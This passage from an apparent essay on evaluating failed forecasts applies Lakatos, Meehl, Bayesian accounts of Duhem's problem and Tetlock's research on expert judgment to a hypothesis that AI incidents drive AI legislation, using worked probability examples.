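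- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new fact that nobody had expected.
- It is also empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true.
- It is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if it does not.

Lakatos called a fact new if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people believed before, so another white swan is not a new fact for someone who has already seen several.

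Le Verrier's two repairs to Newton's theory were both theoretically progressive, since each predicted an unknown body. Only the repair that led to Neptune was empirically progressive. But the failure to find Vulcan would not have made Newton's whole programme degenerate, because Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step and empirical progress only occasionally.

Lakatos illustrated this leniency in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) with an example from his lectures. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, and astronomers build a bigger telescope but find nothing. The Newtonian then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet, and they send up a satellite, which records no cloud. Next he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. He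 never blames Newton, but each suggestion gives people something new to look for, and if one is later confirmed, Lakatos counts the episode as a success.

He also did not think that failed predictions could refute a theory by themselves. He considered a theory falsified only when a rival explained everything the theory got right and also predicted new facts, some of which were confirmed. On this view, H could survive any number of incidents that led to no law. To falsify H, the rival view that organised interests decide what AI law a country gets would have to explain the laws that did follow incidents and also correctly predict something that believers in H did not expect.

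It is less clear whether Lakatos thought people should always wait for a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he did not, because he seems to have thought that people could reasonably give up Marxism without a replacement. Like Popper, he complained that Marxists explained away their failed predictions, such as the one that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrialised society. He added that none of their explanations had led to a successful new prediction.

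### Three kinds of ad hoc repair

People often call a repair "ad hoc" when they simply dislike it. Lakatos distinguished three faults that the phrase can refer to:

- The repair predicts nothing new.
- It predicts something new, but none of the new predictions come true.
- It predicts something new and is partly right, but it has no connection with the programme's plan.

Here, "ad hoc repair" without qualification means a repair that predicts nothing new. The proposal of the planet Vulcan was a repair whose new predictions all failed. Lakatos gave the radiation formula Max Planck published in 1900 as an example of a successful but unconnected repair.

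The requirement of a connection deals with a loophole in the definitions. Suppose that no law follows an AI incident, and a believer in H responds by adding a forecast that next year's wheat harvest will be unusually poor. If the harvest is poor, the enlarged theory has correctly predicted a new fact, so it counts as progress under the definitions. Lakatos admitted that he could rule this out only by demanding that the addition be connected to the rest of the theory by more than the word "and", and that this was a concession to Duhem, who had left such matters to good sense. The concession seems harmless for the harvest forecast, but people will disagree about whether less absurd additions are connected to the theory.

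### When a theory has earned a defence

Lakatos developed this last part of his account after discussions with the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who later took up the more practical question of when a theory is worth repairing. Repairs take time and money, and most theories are not worth the trouble. Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, recommends defending a theory after a failure only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record of predictions, and is not clearly degenerating.

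His other condition is that a prediction counts towards that record only if its success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if there were no truth in the theory. A meteorologist's theory gets no credit for correctly predicting that it will rain at some point next April. It gets a good deal of credit for correctly predicting which five days will have rain, and more if it also predicts the amount on each day.

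By this standard, a precise prediction that narrowly fails can be worth more than a vague one that succeeds. Suppose one theory implies that the correlation between two things is above zero, and another implies that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Correlations can run from −1 to 1, so the first theory allows half of the possible range and the second allows a tenth. If researchers measure 0.4, only the first theory's prediction is correct, but Meehl would take the second theory more seriously because its prediction was much more precise and missed by only a twentieth of the range.

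He thought that the social sciences were especially short of such successes, because in human affairs nearly everything is correlated with nearly everything else. He and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in one data set and found a statistically significant relationship in 92% of the pairs, including one between the workshop courses that boys preferred at school and the Lutheran synod they belonged to. A psychologist who predicts only that two things are related will usually be right, whatever the merits of the theory. The same goes for a campaigner who predicts that officials will talk about AI more after an accident.

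### Two repairs to the same failed forecast

Taken together, Lakatos's and Meehl's conditions suggest five questions about a strategy whose prediction has failed:

1. Had its supporters already made predictions that came true and would have been surprising if the core claim were false?
2. Does the repaired strategy still explain those successes?
3. Does it lead to a prediction that people would not have made from the earlier version or from a rival?
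4. Has any such prediction come true?
5. Does the repair develop the core claim, or is it merely attached to it?

In this invented example, an AI system in a hospital prescribes the wrong doses and forty patients die. Believers in H predict that the national parliament will pass a binding measure within two years, and it does not. An earlier successful prediction gives them some reason to keep H despite this failure. After an accident that killed six people, they predicted that a bill stuck in committee for years would pass within three months. It passed in ten weeks, although the industry's own lobbyists had expected it to fail.

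One believer proposes that the forty deaths did create political will, but that it faded within about six months, before parliament had a bill to vote on. This changes the assumption that a government needs enough time to act, because time beyond the first six months no longer helps. The believer publishes a prediction that, after the next serious incident, governments with a bill already drafted will pass it within six months, and governments that only then start drafting will not pass one.

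The next incident happens in a federation of sixteen states that regulate their own hospitals. Four of the states have had draft bills for three years. Within six months three of the four pass theirs, and over the following two years only one of the other twelve states passes a law. If having a draft made no difference and every group of four states was equally likely to act, the chance that at least three of the four had drafts would be 49 in 1,820, or about 2.7%.

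This repair does well on all five questions. It still explains the earlier success, since that bill was ready and passed quickly. The new prediction conflicts with the original version, which implied that more laws would pass as time went on. The new prediction was wrong about two of the sixteen states, a near miss of the sort Meehl would credit. The repair also develops the core claim by adding how long political will lasts.

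The states with drafts left their bills unused for three years, then passed them within months of an accident. Stronger support for regulation might explain why these states acted before the others, but it doesn't explain that timing.

Another believer explains the national parliament's inaction by saying that forty deaths were too few. This is an ad hoc repair. It sets no threshold, so if ninety people die in the next incident and no law follows, the believer could say that ninety were too few as well. It also fails to explain why a law followed six deaths earlier. A threshold of, say, a hundred deaths would give the repair some content, because it would rule out laws after smaller incidents, which the original theory led people to expect. But the law that followed six deaths would already count against it.

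Both believers began with the same record, so Meehl's first condition does not separate them. A good record makes it reasonable to look for a repair, but it does not make a bad repair acceptable.

### When to give up

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend made the best-known objection to his view in the same volume. He argued that standards like these have practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like a degenerating series may be the start of a long advance. But "if you are permitted to wait," Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Any time limit invites the criticism that Lakatos had made of simpler versions of Popper's view, that they condemn theories too soon.

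The history of chemistry supports Feyerabend. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. But chlorine's weight was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had once been sympathetic, concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the 1880s William Crookes proposed new theories of how to separate the elements, which turned out to be false. Ernest Rutherford's school established only after 1910 that an element can have forms that behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in weight, so 35.5 is an average. A limit of fifty or even ninety years would have ended work on Prout's idea too early.

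Peter Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, made a similar mistake in 1974 when he argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups formed a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to be the reason, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

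Lakatos replied in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. A scientist may stick with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as he admits its poor record. Lakatos wrote that "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk.

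Feyerabend objected that a standard that never requires anyone to give up a theory is hardly different from no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a standard to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. It says that Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer, and it treats the problem as unsolved.

Lakatos also went beyond appraisal to give advice. In the same reply, he said journals should refuse papers that merely defend a degenerating programme and research foundations should refuse to fund it. A foundation that followed this advice would have to decide how long a programme must degenerate before it refuses funding, which is the question Feyerabend had raised. Lakatos conceded that such decisions require common sense and can be controversial.

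Feyerabend seems right that nobody can use Lakatos's rules to work out when to abandon a strategy, but the rules can still help a ministry choose between two strategies today. If one strategy's supporters have made three repairs and no successful new prediction, while the other's have made one repair and predicted something surprising, the ministry has a reason to prefer the second, even without knowing whether the first will recover in ten years.

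### What counts as new

At first Lakatos did not count a prediction as new if people already knew the fact. Under this rule, Einstein's explanation of the drift in Mercury's orbit could not count as progress, because astronomers already knew about the drift. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if the core of the programme was not designed to explain it and no rival predicted it. Einstein had built his theory to solve other problems, so on Zahar's definition the drift counts in its favour. Lakatos accepted the change.

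Some philosophers deny that timing matters. John Stuart Mill complained in 1843 about people who gave a hypothesis extra credit for anticipating facts, and John Maynard Keynes argued that the probability of a theory given some evidence cannot depend on when somebody produced the evidence. They have a point about logic, but a person who knows the results can choose a theory to fit them, and timing is often the best clue to whether this has happened. Someone who looked at the sixteen states after the vote could find a feature that most of the four acting states shared, such as an election due that year or a governor who used to be a doctor.

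Zahar's definition makes this harder to check because it depends on how somebody arrived at the theory. Historians can examine the papers and calculations physicists leave, but a strategist's reasoning may be classified or unrecorded, so an outsider often cannot tell whether the strategist designed a repair to fit the facts it supposedly predicts. Publishing the prediction before the outcome is known, as Popper recommended for other reasons, removes most of the doubt.

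Lakatos also accepted that people may not recognise a prediction as new until long afterwards. Supporters of the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles, seemed for decades only to reinterpret others' findings. In 1905 the theory explained why tiny grains suspended in a liquid jiggle, and the earlier work then looked like a series of discoveries about atoms. A government deciding next year's budget cannot allow for such late recognition, as historians can.

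### Scientists can wait, but strategists have to commit

Prout's supporters were out of favour for most of a century, and the main loss was some chemists' time. A government that sticks with a failing strategy may lose a war, or wait years for an accident to produce a law it could have obtained another way. If it gives up the strategy too soon, it may not get the chance to start again.

One reply is to separate studying a strategy from relying on it. A campaign group can move most of its money elsewhere while two analysts go on testing whether political will fades after six months. Lakatos similarly answered Feyerabend by leaving individuals free to pursue a degenerating programme, though he did not want foundations to pay for it. Separating study from reliance works for commitments that people can divide, but it is less useful to a cabinet deciding whether to go to war, which cannot hold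 back most of the decision until the evidence improves.

The scientist in Lakatos's risky game gambles mainly with his own career, whereas a strategist gambles with other people's money and sometimes their lives. Honestly reporting a strategy's poor record is therefore not enough to justify continuing with it. A strategy with a poor record may still be worth a small bet if success would matter enormously and the alternatives are worse, and one with a good record may be useless if it cannot work in time. To compare them, officials need to estimate how likely each is to succeed. Lakatos gave no way to do this, and he mocked philosophers who hoped that a machine could "flash up instantly" how strongly the evidence confirmed a theory.

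## The view that blame for failure can be divided by probability

Whether officials should keep relying on a strategy after it fails depends partly on how likely its core claim still is to be true. Bayesians think they can work this out with probability theory. They accept Duhem's argument but point out that a failure can make one claim much less likely while hardly affecting another, and they have a way to calculate how much the probability of each changes.

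They treat a probability as a degree of belief. The prior probability of a claim is how likely someone judges it to be before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is how likely they should judge it to be afterwards. Bayes's theorem connects the two:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior probability of a claim h, and P(h|e) is its posterior probability given the evidence e. P(e|h), called a likelihood, is the probability of e if h is true, and P(e) is the overall probability of e.

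### How the calculation works

Let h be a strategy's core claim and let a be its auxiliary assumptions taken together, so that a is true only if all of them are. Let e be the failure of the predicted result. Since h and a together rule out e, a failure can occur when h is true only if a is false:

P(e|h) = P(e|h, not-a) × (1 − P(a|h))

If h is false, e can occur whether or not a is true, and P(e|not-h) is a weighted average of the likelihoods in those two cases.

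The rest is easier in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. In this form the theorem becomes:

posterior odds of h = prior odds of h × P(e|h) / P(e|not-h)

A core claim therefore loses little from a failure that was almost as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

### The Moon's apparent acceleration

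The standard example comes from astronomy. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) returns to a case he had first analysed three years earlier. The Moon appeared to be speeding up slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the observed rate, which astronomers considered a triumph. John Couch Adams then found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer fitted. Astronomers treated the same observations as a minor embarrassment.

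They blamed the auxiliary assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If tidal friction slows the Earth, the days lengthen, and the Moon appears to speed up to anyone who measures time in days.

Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth 0.6, and took the two to be independent. He put the chance of an effect in the right direction and of about the right size at 1 in 20 if something was disturbing the Earth's rotation, whether or not Newton was right. If nothing was disturbing it and Newton was wrong, a rival theory had to explain the effect, and most rivals had the same difficulty as Newton's. Dorling supposed that theories predicting such an effect held only 2% of the probability a scientist of the time gave to rivals. Multiplying this by the same 1 in 20 gives a likelihood of 1 in 1,000.

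| Newton's theory | Assumption about the Earth | Prior | Likelihood of the observation | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.02006. The two rows in which Newton's theory is true contribute 0.018, so its posterior probability is 0.018 / 0.02006, or about 0.897. The rows in which the assumption is true contribute only 0.00006, so the assumption's posterior probability is about 0.003. The failed prediction barely lowers the probability of Newton's theory, and nearly all the blame falls on the assumption.

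The figure of 1 in 20 does not affect the result, because it is a factor in every nonzero likelihood and cancels out. The priors also matter less than one might expect. With a prior of 0.99 for the assumption, Newton's theory falls to 0.75 and the assumption to 0.165. If the original priors are swapped, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. Dorling concludes that philosophers are wrong to suppose that a failed prediction generally counts most against the least probable claim in a group. In all these versions, Newton's theory loses much less probability than the assumption because so few of its rivals would have predicted the result better.

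On the same figures, astronomers' enthusiasm for Laplace's result was reasonable. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reports that if Laplace had been right, the probability of Newton's theory would have risen from 0.9 to 0.996 and that of the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.964. The success would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, whereas the failure multiplied them by 0.97. One such success would outweigh more than a hundred such failures, if each failure involved a different auxiliary assumption of the same kind.

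Dorling did not intend this as a defence of Lakatos, though it looks like one. Lakatos thought that a programme could survive many failures with only occasional successes. Dorling's original paper, quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, calls the relaxed attitude to refutation "rationally justified only under certain stringent conditions". The theory's probability must start well above 0.5, and no plausible rival may readily explain the awkward result.

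### Why strategies get less protection than Newton

Those conditions seldom hold outside physics. Dorling points to Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When living standards rose instead, a Marxist could blame an auxiliary assumption, for instance by saying that workers had gained unexpected power. But most rival theories had implied this rise, so the result favoured them however the Marxist explained it.

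If Newton's rivals had all predicted the Moon's apparent acceleration, the likelihood in the third row of the table would be 0.05 rather than 0.001. The probability of Newton's theory would fall from 0.9 to 0.78, and that of the assumption about the Earth from 0.6 to 0.13. The assumption would still take more of the blame, but the theory's chance of being false would more than double.

H, the claim about AI harm and political will, resembles Marx's theory more than Newton's in this respect. Someone who thinks organised interests decide a country's AI laws would expect most incidents to produce no law. When no law follows an incident, believers in H can reasonably suspect an auxiliary assumption, but they cannot say that people who hold this rival view were equally surprised.

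### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. The complaint has some force, because Dorling needs to know how likely the observation was if Newton was right and the assumption wrong, and if Newton was wrong and the assumption right. Someone who believes that evidence bears only on the whole group of claims would ask where those figures came from.

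Strevens proposed to consider only the fact that h and a are not both true. This is the part of the evidence that raises Duhem's problem, and everyone accepts it. His idealisation is that e bears on h only by refuting the pair, so that learning e has the same effect on h as learning that the pair is false. The probability that h is true and a false is P(h)(1 − P(a|h)), and the probability that the pair is false is 1 − P(a|h)P(h). Dividing the first by the second gives:

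P(h|e) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

The calculation needs only how probable the core claim was and how probable the assumptions were if the core claim is true, so nobody has to estimate a likelihood for e.

Take a strategy whose core claim has a prior probability of 0.7. In one version its auxiliary assumptions are fairly solid, with a 0.6 chance of all being true. In the other they are doubtful, with a 0.2 chance. After one failure, the solid version gives 0.7 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.42), or 0.48, and the doubtful version gives 0.7 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.14), or 0.65. Applying the formula again after each further failure gives these results:

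| Failed predictions | Core claim, solid assumptions (0.6) | Core claim, doubtful assumptions (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The numbers are illustrative. They depend on the auxiliaries being independent of the core claim, and on each prediction using new auxiliaries that are independent of the earlier ones.

After three failures, someone who relied on solid assumptions should think the core claim is probably false, but someone who relied on doubtful ones can still think it slightly more likely true than false. Failure counts little against a strategy that rests on doubtful assumptions because its prediction was never firm. With a prior of 0.7 for the core claim and 0.2 for the assumptions, the chance that both were true was 0.14, so a forecaster with those beliefs had little reason to promise the result.

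Outsiders can check whether a group gives its assumptions the same probabilities before and after a failure. Suppose a campaign group tells its funders that a law will probably follow the next serious incident, then explains afterwards that a workable bill was never likely to be ready. It used a high probability for its assumptions when it asked for money and a low one when it explained the failure. If the group learned something in between, it should be able to say what. If the five assumptions discussed earlier each have an independent 80% chance of holding, their joint probability is 0.33, and a failure would lower the probability of a core claim from 0.7 to 0.61. A group that gave those figures in advance could fairly use them afterwards.

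Doubtful assumptions also reduce how much a successful prediction supports the core claim. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of passing a law for unrelated reasons whenever h or a is false. If the law passes, the probability of the core claim rises from 0.7 to 0.94 with the solid assumptions, but only to 0.87 with the doubtful ones.

### When the assumptions are not fresh or independent

Supporters of a strategy often give the same excuse for each failure. If all three predictions depended on one unchanging assumption, such as that officials in a certain country read AI accidents as signs of worse to come, the failures would not keep lowering the probability of the core claim, h, as they do in the table. The first failure shows that h and this assumption are not both true, and later failures show only the same thing. On Strevens's idealisation, the probability of h would fall from 0.7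 to 0.48 after the first failure and then stay there.

People who blame the same assumption every time should also stop predicting the result in that country until they have some reason to think the assumption has changed, which limits how often they can reuse the excuse. If they act to make the assumption true, another failure is harder to explain away. Suppose they blame the lack of a bill, draft one, and then give their assumptions a 0.9 chance of holding. Another failure would lower the probability of the core claim from 0.48 to 0.09.

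Independence can fail too, for instance if developers who believe H prepare their opposition in advance. The formula allows for this because it uses P(a|h) rather than P(a). If the solid assumptions had only a 0.3 chance of holding when the core claim is true, one failure would lower the claim's probability to 0.62, not 0.48. A supporter could abuse this adjustment by inventing reasons why the core claim, if true, would make its own predictions fail, so those reasons need evidence of their own.

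### Whether the idealisation is too strong

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealisation is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. His formula agrees with the full theorem only if the failure was exactly as likely when h is true and a is false as when h is false. In the lunar example, those likelihoods were 0.05 and 0.0206, so Strevens's formula gives Newton's theory a posterior probability of 0.78, well below Dorling's 0.897.

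Strevens replied that Fitelson and Waterman had misinterpreted his central claim. His formula is easier to defend as describing only part of the evidence's effect. In the lunar case, learning that the theory and the assumption are not both true multiplies the odds for Newton by 0.4, which takes them from 9 to 3.6, or a probability of 0.78. We also learn that the Moon appears to speed up by a particular amount, which Newton's rivals mostly could not explain. That multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.0206, or about 2.4, and brings the probability back up to 0.897. Strevens's formula covers the first multiplication, but the second requires the likelihoods he wanted to avoid.

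How much this matters for a strategy depends on what happened. If H is false, or if H is true but one of its auxiliary assumptions is false, a law will probably pass only for unrelated reasons. "No law" is then about equally likely in both cases, so the idealisation is reasonable. It also gives the same answer as Dorling's calculation for a case in which every rival predicts the failure, which is roughly H's situation.

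But Dorling shows that the details of a result can support a theory even when the result contradicts the theory's prediction. An experiment by Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the predicted one by a factor of two. Physicists still took it as strong support, because they would hardly have expected anything like it if the idea were wrong. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

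A late law could support H in the same way. Suppose that believers predict a binding measure within two years of an accident, and parliament passes one after two years and three months. They might put the chance of a law at about that time at 40% if H is true and their timing assumption is false, but at only 5% if H is false. With solid assumptions, learning only that H and the timing assumption are not both true would lower the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.48, but learning when the law passed would raise it to 0.88. This is the probabilistic version of Meehl's preference for a precise near miss over a vague success. The increase depends entirely on the 40% and the 5%, and people who choose those figures after the event can make almost any failure seem to support H.

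### Mayo's objection

Mayo (1996) raises a more basic objection in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter of her book on experimental knowledge. She calls Dorling's example a "homework problem". Given any historical verdict, a Bayesian can find prior probabilities and likelihoods that reproduce it. Swapping the figures for Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption shifts the blame to Newton's theory. The calculation shows what somebody with certain beliefs should conclude, but Duhem wanted to know which claim was false.

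She also thinks that 0.003 is much too low a probability for the assumption about the Earth. Astronomers had only modest evidence for the assumption, so they could not rule out that it was to blame. She considers this a good reason not to condemn Newton's theory, but not evidence that tidal friction was the cause. Showing that would have required a severe test for tidal friction. Her approach lets an investigator say that the source of the error is still unknown, whereas Dorling's calculation distributes the blame immediately.

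Mayo gives the 1919 eclipse as an example of how scientists decide what to blame for a failed prediction. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and astronomers argued about whether a distorted mirror was responsible. Arthur Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, but nobody treated the strength of his belief as evidence. He and others had to argue from the data that the mirror was at fault.

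Dorling discusses the same photographs, and his account is closer to Mayo's than Mayo's criticism suggests. He points out that heat could easily have distorted the mirror and moved the star images towards the positions Newton's theory implied, whereas it was hard to think of anything that would have moved the images in the other telescope towards Einstein's. This argument concerns likelihoods and doesn't depend on anyone's prior for Einstein's theory. Dorling and Mayo do disagree about the history. Dorling says that astronomers had no direct evidence of distortion at the time, while Mayo says that Eddington's analysis of the data implicated the mirror.

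Likelihoods are not always so easy to find, because P(e|not-h) covers every alternative to h, including those nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called the question of how probable the evidence is on all these alternatives "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future of science. Hartmann, who defends the Bayesian approach in general, accepts in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (2024) that new theories create a difficulty for it. Including an unknown theory under "not-h" doesn't help much if nobody knows what it predicts. Le Verrier, for example, could not have estimated in 1859 how well general relativity would account for Mercury's orbit. Hartmann also doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

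The difficulty is smaller for strategies, but it remains. To estimate how often governments pass laws when H is false, an analyst can at least look at how often they pass comparable laws when no accident has occurred. This rate is only a rough guide, because an unfamiliar cause might lead governments to pass laws only after accidents.

### How two analysts can blame different things

Two people can apply the same formula to the same failure and reach opposite conclusions. In an invented example, Ines and Marek work for a foundation that has supported a strategy based on H. Ines gives H a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumptions 0.5. Marek gives H 0.5 and the assumptions 0.9. Both think there is a 45% chance that H and the assumptions are all true.

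An accident occurs, but no law follows. Using Strevens's formula, Ines lowers the probability of H only to 0.82 and that of the assumptions to 0.09, while Marek gets the same two figures in reverse. Ines therefore blames an assumption and Marek blames the strategy, though neither has reasoned badly from their starting probabilities.

Chemists were in a similar position over Prout's idea that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach assigned a prior probability of 0.9 to the idea and 0.6 to the accuracy of the measurements. According to *The Duhem Problem*, chlorine's measured weight, which is not a whole multiple, then lowers these probabilities to 0.878 and 0.073 respectively, which would explain why Prout's supporters blamed the measurements. But chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical. With the likelihoods that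 Howson and Urbach's figures imply, a chemist who initially gave Prout's idea a probability of 0.2 would lower it to 0.17 and still give the measurements an even chance of being accurate.

Bayesians usually answer that such differences shrink as evidence accumulates. Dorling's reconstruction of two physics experiments shows how quickly this can happen. Richard Holt and John Clauser were testing whether certain correlations that quantum theory predicts occur. Dorling supposes that both gave quantum theory a 45% chance and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. Holt did not detect the correlations, which should have lowered the probability of quantum theory to 14%. Clauser then detected them, with only about a 1% chance of a fluke. Even his preliminary result should have raised the probability to 89%, because poor equipment could easily miss real correlations but would rarely produce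 false ones.

A missing law is more like Holt's result than Clauser's, because many things can prevent a law. Further failures of the same kind may therefore bring Ines's and Marek's estimates together slowly. Evidence about the assumptions can do this much faster. Suppose the foundation pays for an inquiry into the assumptions that the bill was workable, the opposition weak and officials alarmed, and the findings are ten times as likely if these assumptions held as if they did not. Ines would lower the probability of H from 0.82 to 0.45, and Marek would lower it from 0.09 to 0.01. If the findings were a hundred times as likely, Ines would lower it to 0.08.

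This is a partial answer to Mayo. Somebody has to examine the assumptions, as she says, and the theorem then shows how far the findings should change each analyst's mind. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that investigators can do without the theorem, because they can test auxiliary hypotheses independently and let the results guide what they do next. That seems right when the tests are decisive. When they only make an assumption somewhat more likely, Ines and Marek still need to decide how much to concede, and the calculation helps with that. Neither method helps much with an assumption that nobody can examine, such as what ministers privately thought about the accident, so the two could disagree about it for years even if both calculate correctly.

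## The view that experts rescue strategies mainly to protect their own beliefs

Ines and Marek each revise their beliefs exactly as far as the formula requires. Many psychologists doubt that experts usually do this. They suspect that experts whose predictions fail blame an auxiliary assumption mainly because admitting the theory was wrong would hurt their pride or their careers. If so, experts learn less from their failures than they should, and outsiders should be wary of how experts explain those failures.

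### A doubtful classic

The most famous story about failed predictions concerns Dorothy Martin, the leader of a small religious group near Chicago. She announced that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter arranged for observers to join the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the most committed members kept their faith when nothing happened, and began seeking converts for the first time. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. He argued that new converts would make the failed belief easier to live with.

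Thomas Kelly's article *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) draws on newly unsealed papers from the study to dispute its account. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date of the flood, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group, for instance by fabricating psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

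*When Prophecy Fails* is therefore poor evidence that failure strengthens belief, though it is important in the history of psychology. Psychologists have other evidence for cognitive dissonance, including laboratory experiments. The best evidence about strategists comes from a much larger study of political experts.

### Comparing experts with their own numbers

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began that study after watching political advisers in the 1980s. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he recalled that liberals had been sure President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet collapse embarrassed both sides, and both explained away their mistakes. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson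 whatever happens.

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over almost twenty years. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A question usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among them.

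Tetlock also wanted to know whether experts changed their minds when they should. On topics such as the future of the Soviet Union and the unity of Canada, he asked them in advance for three probabilities: that their own understanding of the situation was correct, that an outcome would occur if that understanding was correct, and that the outcome would occur if a rival view was correct. He called these "reputational bets". Once the outcome was known, he asked how confident they now were in their own view and compared their answers with the probabilities given by Bayes's theorem.

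Suppose an expert is 80% confident that a regime cannot reform itself, which is odds of 4 to 1. She puts the chance of serious reform within five years at 20% if she is right and 80% if her rivals are. If the regime reforms, she should multiply her odds by 0.2 / 0.8, which lowers them to 1 to 1, or 50%. Tetlock could then compare that 30-point drop with how much she actually lowered her confidence.

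He divided the experts by how they thought, using labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones and are more willing to criticise themselves. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a failed forecast hedgehogs revised their beliefs by 19% of the required amount and foxes by 59%, and Collins gives the same figures. LeCompte also reports that after a successful forecast hedgehogs revised theirs by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%.

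Applied to the expert in the example, those percentages give these results:

| What happens | Confidence before | Bayes's theorem | Hedgehog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regime reforms (forecast fails) | 80% | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| It does not reform (forecast succeeds) | 80% | 94% | 91% | 88% |

Hedgehogs responded more than foxes did when a forecast succeeded. People usually quote only the figures for failed forecasts, which make hedgehogs look merely slow to change their minds. If the expert makes two forecasts like this one, and one succeeds and the other fails, the evidence cancels out and she should end at 80%, where she began, but a hedgehog would end at about 88%. After enough mixed results, a hedgehog could become nearly certain of a theory that the evidence had done nothing to support. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after a failure.

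These percentages depend on the experts' initial probabilities, which Collins points out they gave in a survey, often without much thought and with little at stake. An expert who had carelessly exaggerated how much an outcome would reveal might sensibly revise their beliefs less than Tetlock's calculation required. That could explain why foxes fell short by about the same proportion after successes and failures, but not why hedgehogs took the numbers seriously when they had been right and largely ignored them when they had been wrong.

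### What the experts said in their defence

Tetlock recorded the reasons experts gave for keeping their views. The main ones, with strategic examples that are mostly invented, are:

- **The conditions were not met.** An adviser predicts that sanctions will force a government to negotiate if its neighbours enforce them. When it refuses, she says that the neighbours let goods through.
- **An outside shock intervened.** A mediator expects talks to end a civil war, but an assassin kills the president who was about to sign.
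- **It almost happened.** Winston Churchill insisted that the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, which was meant to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War, had nearly worked.
- **It will happen later.** An exile who expected a blockade to bring down a regime in two years now says that it will take ten.
- **Politics is unpredictable.** A planner who was 90% sure that an insurgency would collapse says that nobody can predict wars.
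- **It was the right mistake to make.** An intelligence chief who warned of an invasion that never came says that it is safer to mobilise for nothing than to be caught unprepared.

LeCompte's list also includes plain bad luck.

An expert who blames a failed prediction on unmet conditions or an outside shock is making Duhem's point that something other than the theory may have been false. Anyone can check such an explanation, for example by finding out whether neighbouring countries enforced the sanctions. The claim that the predicted event will happen later is harder to check, but if the expert gives a new date, the theory faces another test.

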